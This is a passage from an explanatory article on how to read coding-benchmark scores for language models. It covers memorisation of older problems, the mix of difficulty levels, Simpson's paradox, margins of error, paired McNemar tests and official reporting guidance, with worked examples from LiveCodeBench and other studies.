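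*AlgoBench* (2026) changed what each problem asks for, so that a memorised solution no longer works. Models scored lower on the altered problems, and the gap was larger for older originals, at 38.2 points for problems published in 2020 and 23.1 for those from 2024. The paper treats the whole gap as a measure of how much memorisation can contribute, but the altered problems may also be harder. If the changes added the same difficulty in every year, the 15-point difference between the 2020 and 2024 gaps is a better estimate of the effect of the extra four years, though it leaves out any memorisation of the 2024 problems.

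Some rewritten problems are harder by design, so a lower score on them doesn't show that models had relied on recalling the originals. *BenchEvolver* (2026) made harder versions of LiveCodeBench problems that current models find easy. The average score on the medium problems fell from 96.5% to 69.6%, but the added difficulty could account for the whole fall.

Wrong answers can give more direct evidence. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) describes a test that changes one central piece of a problem's logic but keeps the function's name, its inputs and most of the wording. A model that only struggles with the new task could fail in many ways. If a model instead writes a program that correctly solves the original problem, it has probably recalled the old solution or misread the new problem as the familiar one.

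## How the mix and number of problems shape an overall score

An overall score is an average, so it depends on how many of the problems are easy and how many are hard. In Li and Krishnamachari's test, GPT-3.5 solved 92% of easy LeetCode problems, 79% of medium ones and 51% of hard ones. On a set that is 50% easy, 40% medium and 10% hard, those rates give

0.50 × 92% + 0.40 × 79% + 0.10 × 51% = 82.7%.

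If the easy and hard shares change places, the same model scores 66.3%.

Hard problems make up a growing share of LiveCodeBench, as described in the previous section. To show the effect of this change alone, the last column of the table applies the same three GPT-3.5 rates, one for each difficulty level, to every set. The counts for the first 511 problems come from Jain and colleagues. For the newest set, *PromptCoT 2.0* (2025) gives a total of 131 problems, which matches the total suggested by *Multi-LCB*'s scores. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) gives the split by difficulty and dates the last of these problems to April 2025.

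| LiveCodeBench problems | Easy | Medium | Hard | Score at 92%, 79% and 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 511 | 182 | 206 | 123 | 76.9% |
| All 1,055 | 322 | 383 | 350 | 73.7% |
| Newest 131 | 31 | 39 | 61 | 69.0% |

A model whose ability never changed would score about 8 points lower on the newest set than on the first. In the Python results from Ivanova and colleagues, Qwen3-235B-Thinking fell from 85.6% on all 1,055 problems to 74.0% on the newest, and the mix could explain part of that drop too. If the model solved 98% of easy problems, 93% of medium ones and 66% of hard ones, it would score 85.6% on the full set and 81.6% on the newest, so the mix would account for 4 of the 11.6 points.

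The mix of websites has changed too. LeetCode supplied 46% of the first 511 problems but only 37% of the newest, and the newest set has none from Codeforces.

### When the total reverses the order

A model can do better in one language than in another at every difficulty level and still get a lower overall score in it, if that language's test has a larger share of hard problems. This can happen even when both tests have the same number of problems, such as 100 each.

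| | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78% |
| Language B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 51% |

Language B scores higher on both easy and hard problems, but its overall score is 27 points lower because most of its problems are hard. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It can't happen when both languages are tested on the same problems, because the mix of easy and hard problems is then the same.

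The remedy is to reweight both languages' scores to the same mix of problems. With equal shares of easy and hard problems, A scores 60% and B scores 67.5%. With A's mix, the scores are 78% and 84%, and with B's mix, they are 42% and 51%. B leads in all three cases, by 6 to 9 percentage points depending on the mix.

The mix of problems can also determine which language scores higher overall. In the earlier worked example of slow Python programs, Python scored 3 points higher than C++ on easy problems and 8 points lower on hard ones. Python therefore has the higher overall score if hard problems make up less than 3/11 (about 27%) of the set, and C++ does if they make up more.

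Reweighting also works only if "hard" means the same thing in both languages. For the reasons given earlier, it probably doesn't in AutoCodeBench, so reweighting by its difficulty labels would not remove the distortion.

### Sets that are too easy or too hard

A gap between languages can appear only on problems that a model solves in one language and fails in the other. Suppose a model solves every easy problem and no hard ones in both Python and Rust, but solves 60% of medium problems in Python and 50% in Rust. That 10-point gap on medium problems produces an overall gap of 4 points if 40% of the set is medium, but only 1 point if 10% is medium.

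A gap between languages can disappear when problems are so hard that all scores are near zero, which researchers call a floor effect, or so easy that all scores are near the maximum, which they call a ceiling effect. GPT-3.5's results on newer LeetCode problems, described in the previous section, show a floor effect. Its Python score was about three times its C score on medium problems, but on hard problems it scored close to zero in all five languages. A reader who saw only the hard-problem results might conclude that it wrote C as well as Python.

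In the HackerNoon test, GPT-5 mini solved 93 of 100 problems in Python and 94 in Java. With so few failures, it is hard to tell whether the model is better at one language than the other. A harder set of problems might or might not reveal a difference.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking whether a benchmark is too easy or too hard to be useful for comparing models before choosing it. A set of problems can also be too easy or too hard for comparing languages, and this depends on the model being tested. LeetCode's newer medium problems revealed a gap between C and Python for GPT-3.5 in 2023, but they would probably reveal little about today's leading models, which solve nearly all of even the site's hard problems.

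### The margin on a single score

Even a well-chosen set is only a sample of the problems that someone could have written. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* problems, with one answer to each, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A score of 70% on 131 problems has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 131), or about 8 points. The model's true success rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 78%. Halving the margin takes four times as many problems.

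The formula for comparing two scores, which the HackerNoon author used, is similar. Two languages with *n* problems each and an average score of *p̄* differ by more than chance would usually produce if the gap exceeds

1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / *n*).

| Problems | Margin on one score of 70% | Gap needed between two scores averaging 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 17 points | 24 points |
| 61 (the hard problems in the newest LiveCodeBench set) | 12 points | 16 points |
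| 100 | 9 points | 13 points |
| 131 | 8 points | 11 points |
| 280 | 5 points | 8 points |
| 1,055 | 3 points | 4 points |

The larger set gives a smaller margin of error, but most of its problems are older, so models are more likely to have been trained on them. A tester has to accept more of one source of error to reduce the other.

This threshold does not correct for an unfair mix of problems. Languages A and B above averaged 64.5% on 100 problems each, which gives a threshold of about 13 points. A's 27-point lead is well above that, even though B did better at both difficulty levels. If the two levels are given equal weight, B leads by 7.5 points. But the margin of error on that lead is about 13 points, because each language has only 20 problems at one of the levels, so those 200 answers don't show which language the model writes better.

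### What the plus-or-minus figures mean

Ivanova and colleagues report GPT-OSS-120B's Python score as 71.1 ± 2.1. The 2.1 is much smaller than a margin of 8 points because it describes only how much the score varied between ten runs on the same 131 problems. It seems to be the standard deviation of single runs. If it were the uncertainty of the ten-run average, single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, but with independent answers to 131 problems it can't be much more than 4.

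*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the specific questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

For benchmark accuracy, only the randomness of the model's answers matters. The average of ten runs has a margin of 1.96 × 2.1/√10, or about 1.3 points. For generalized accuracy, the choice of problems matters too, and the printed figure makes it possible to estimate how much:

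- The total variance of a single answer is 0.711 × 0.289, or about 0.205.
- The part that comes from inconsistent answers to the same problem is 131 × 0.021², or about 0.058.
- The remaining 0.148 comes from differences between problems.

Averaging ten runs divides the variance between runs by ten and leaves the variance between problems unchanged. The margin becomes 1.96 × √((0.148 + 0.0058)/131), or 6.7 points, compared with 7.8 for one run. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 6.6. After a few runs, a tester's money is better spent on new problems than on more runs.

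The ten runs can also make a score look too certain. They produce 1,310 programs per language, and treating these as independent results gives a margin of error of 2.5 points instead of 6.7. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model scores, cites work by Miller showing that standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times as large as those that don't.

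A large plus-or-minus figure can indicate a problem with the runs. OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B scored 56.0 ± 12.4 in Python. Random variation in independent answers would produce a figure of at most about 4.3 points, so something probably changed between runs or affected many answers at once. The same model scored 62.8 ± 3.6 at a higher temperature, so the lower score may understate its ability in Python.

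### Pairing the results

The two-score threshold assumes that each language was tested on a separate sample of problems, so it wastes information when both were tested on the same ones. In that case, only the problems that the model solves in just one language help show which language it does better in. Problems easy enough to solve in both, or too hard to solve in either, don't separate the two.

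McNemar's test uses only those problems. If *b* problems were solved only in the first language and *c* only in the second, it calculates

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

If the languages are equally good, each of these problems is like a coin toss, and the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

In Souza and colleagues' results, Phi-4 solved 35 problems only in Python and 28 only in C++. The test gives (35 − 28)²/63 = 0.78, far below 3.84. Sixty-three coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more than four times in ten, so there is no evidence that Phi-4 does better in either language overall. This doesn't prove that it does equally well in both, and it could still do better in C++ on hard problems and in Python on easy ones, with the two differences cancelling out.

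Comparing two languages on the same problems makes a smaller gap detectable. With 63 of the 280 problems solved in only one of the two languages, a gap of about 5.6 points would reach the McNemar threshold, compared with 8.0 points for separate samples.

Pairing also changes the result for GPT-5 mini in the HackerNoon test, where the model solved 93 problems in Python and 80 in Rust, a gap the author called non-significant. A paired test puts the gap above the 5% significance threshold, which can be shown even without the results for each problem. The model failed seven problems in Python, so it can have solved at most seven in Rust but not Python, and therefore at most 20 in Python but not Rust. Even at those maximums, the test statistic is 13²/27 = 6.3, above the threshold of 3.84. The gap still isn't conclusive, because it is one of 15 comparisons with Python in the article.

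When a model answers each problem several times in each of two languages, a tester can subtract one language's share of correct programs from the other's for each problem. The average of these differences is the gap between the languages, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of problems. Ivanova and colleagues' ten runs would allow this calculation, but it requires results for each problem, which a table of overall scores doesn't include.

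Even a paired test, which uses the same problems in both languages, needs many problems to detect a small gap. Suppose the true gap is 5 points and, as with Phi-4, 22.5% of problems are solved in only one of the two languages. A paired test then needs about 700 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and a test using separate samples needs nearly 1,500 per language. A paired test on 131 problems will usually miss a gap of that size, so finding "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the two languages are equal.

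### Twenty-nine problems in three tiers

Dividing a small set of tasks into difficulty tiers leaves few tasks in each. In *A Showdown of ChatGPT vs DeepSeek in Solving Programming Tasks*, Shakya, Vadiee and Khalil (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 the same 29 Codeforces tasks. Each model wrote one C++ program per task, and Codeforces judged it.

| Tier | Tasks | Solved by o3-mini | Solved by DeepSeek-R1 | Solved only by o3-mini | Solved only by DeepSeek-R1 |
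|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 11 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Hard | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 29 | 16 | 10 | 7 | 1 |

Shakya and colleagues conclude that o3-mini outperforms DeepSeek-R1 on medium tasks, scoring about 55% against 18%, and suggest that more training on contest problems may be the reason. But each task changes a score by 9 points, so the 36-point gap is a difference of four tasks.

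Six medium tasks were solved by only one of the two models, and o3-mini solved five of them. Six coin tosses would split at least this unevenly 14 times in 64, or 22% of the time. Over all 29 tasks the split is seven to one, and eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 7% of the time. McNemar's formula gives 4.5 for the seven-to-one split, above the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is an approximation that works poorly with so few problems, so the coin-toss calculation is more reliable. The results lean towards o3-mini but don't establish that it is better, and they give no reason to look for a cause specific to medium tasks.

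Scores of 0% and 100% are no more certain. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the nine hard tasks, but a model that solves 28% of such tasks would fail all nine about one time in 20. The simple margin formula wrongly gives a margin of zero for a score of 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable near these extremes, gives a plausible range of 70% to 100% for o3-mini's nine out of nine.

The paper also combines its results into a weighted score. An accepted medium task is worth twice as much as an easy one and a hard task three times as much, with deductions for time and memory. On this score, o3-mini did better on medium tasks (11.64) than on easy ones (8.86), although it solved all the easy tasks and only about half of the medium ones. Most of that difference comes from the weights, because six medium tasks are worth up to 12 points and nine easy ones up to 9.

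Shakya and colleagues acknowledge that 29 tasks are few. Unlike many larger studies, which give only totals, they printed the result for every task, so a paired test is possible.

### What a score report should state

Much of this is now official guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting standard errors or intervals with every result, running several trials per question, and choosing the number of questions by power analysis, the kind of calculation that gave 700 problems above. It also warns that averages are not sufficient on their own, and recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs and outputs along with the settings that produced them. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives no threshold for when a gap between two languages is large enough to act on.

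NIST is working on similar practices. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 with a section on analysing and reporting results, and the report by Keller and colleagues followed in February. *New Report*, NIST's summary of that report, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a report has to specify which accuracy its error bars describe. A checklist for conference papers, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), calls for the source of the variation and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

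Keller and colleagues also recommend a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, much like the item response theory described earlier. In tests on 22 leading models, it often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. If the labels on coding problems are as unreliable, reweighting scores by them will only partly correct for differences in the mix of problems.

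A usable statement of a coding score might read: "GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning effort, temperature 0.2, Python, 6 seconds per test: average pass@1 of 71.1% over ten runs on 131 LiveCodeBench problems from February to April 2025 (31 easy, 39 medium, 61 hard). The 95% margin for similar problems is 6.7 points." A full report would add the score and number of problems in each tier, the compiler or interpreter version and the prompt. Researchers comparing languages also need to report whether the problems were identical, how many problems the model solved in only one language, and how many pairs of languages they compared. Twelve languages make 66 pairs, and about three of those would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance even if the model were equally good at all twelve.

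The most useful addition is a file listing the verdict on every answer by problem, language and run. Readers can then weight the problems to match their own mix, leave out problems they distrust and run the paired test themselves.
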